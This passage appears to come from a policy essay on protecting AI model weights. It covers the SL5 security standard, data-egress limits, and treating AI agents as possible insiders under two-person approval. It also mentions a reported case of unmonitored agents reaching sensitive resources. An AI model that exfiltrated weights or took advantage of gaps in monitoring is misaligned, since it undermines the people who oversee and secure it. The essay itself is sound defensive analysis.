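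The first draft of the SL5 standard has no measures designed for misaligned models, but some of its general measures would help. Experiments that a model writes for itself would run outside the weight enclaves with limited privileges, and a physical limit on outgoing data would slow an agent as much as it would a human thief. Companies still have to apply such limits to every agent. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

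The nuclear controls on trusted people carry over to weights if companies apply them to copying rather than everyday use. A design basis threat for weights should count employees, contractors and AI agents as possible insiders. It should require vetting and two-person approval for anyone who can copy the weights or change the code that reads them, and the regulator should know how many such people there are. The same controls would protect know-how only if they covered most of the research staff, which few companies could accept. Know-how therefore needs a separate and probably weaker standard.
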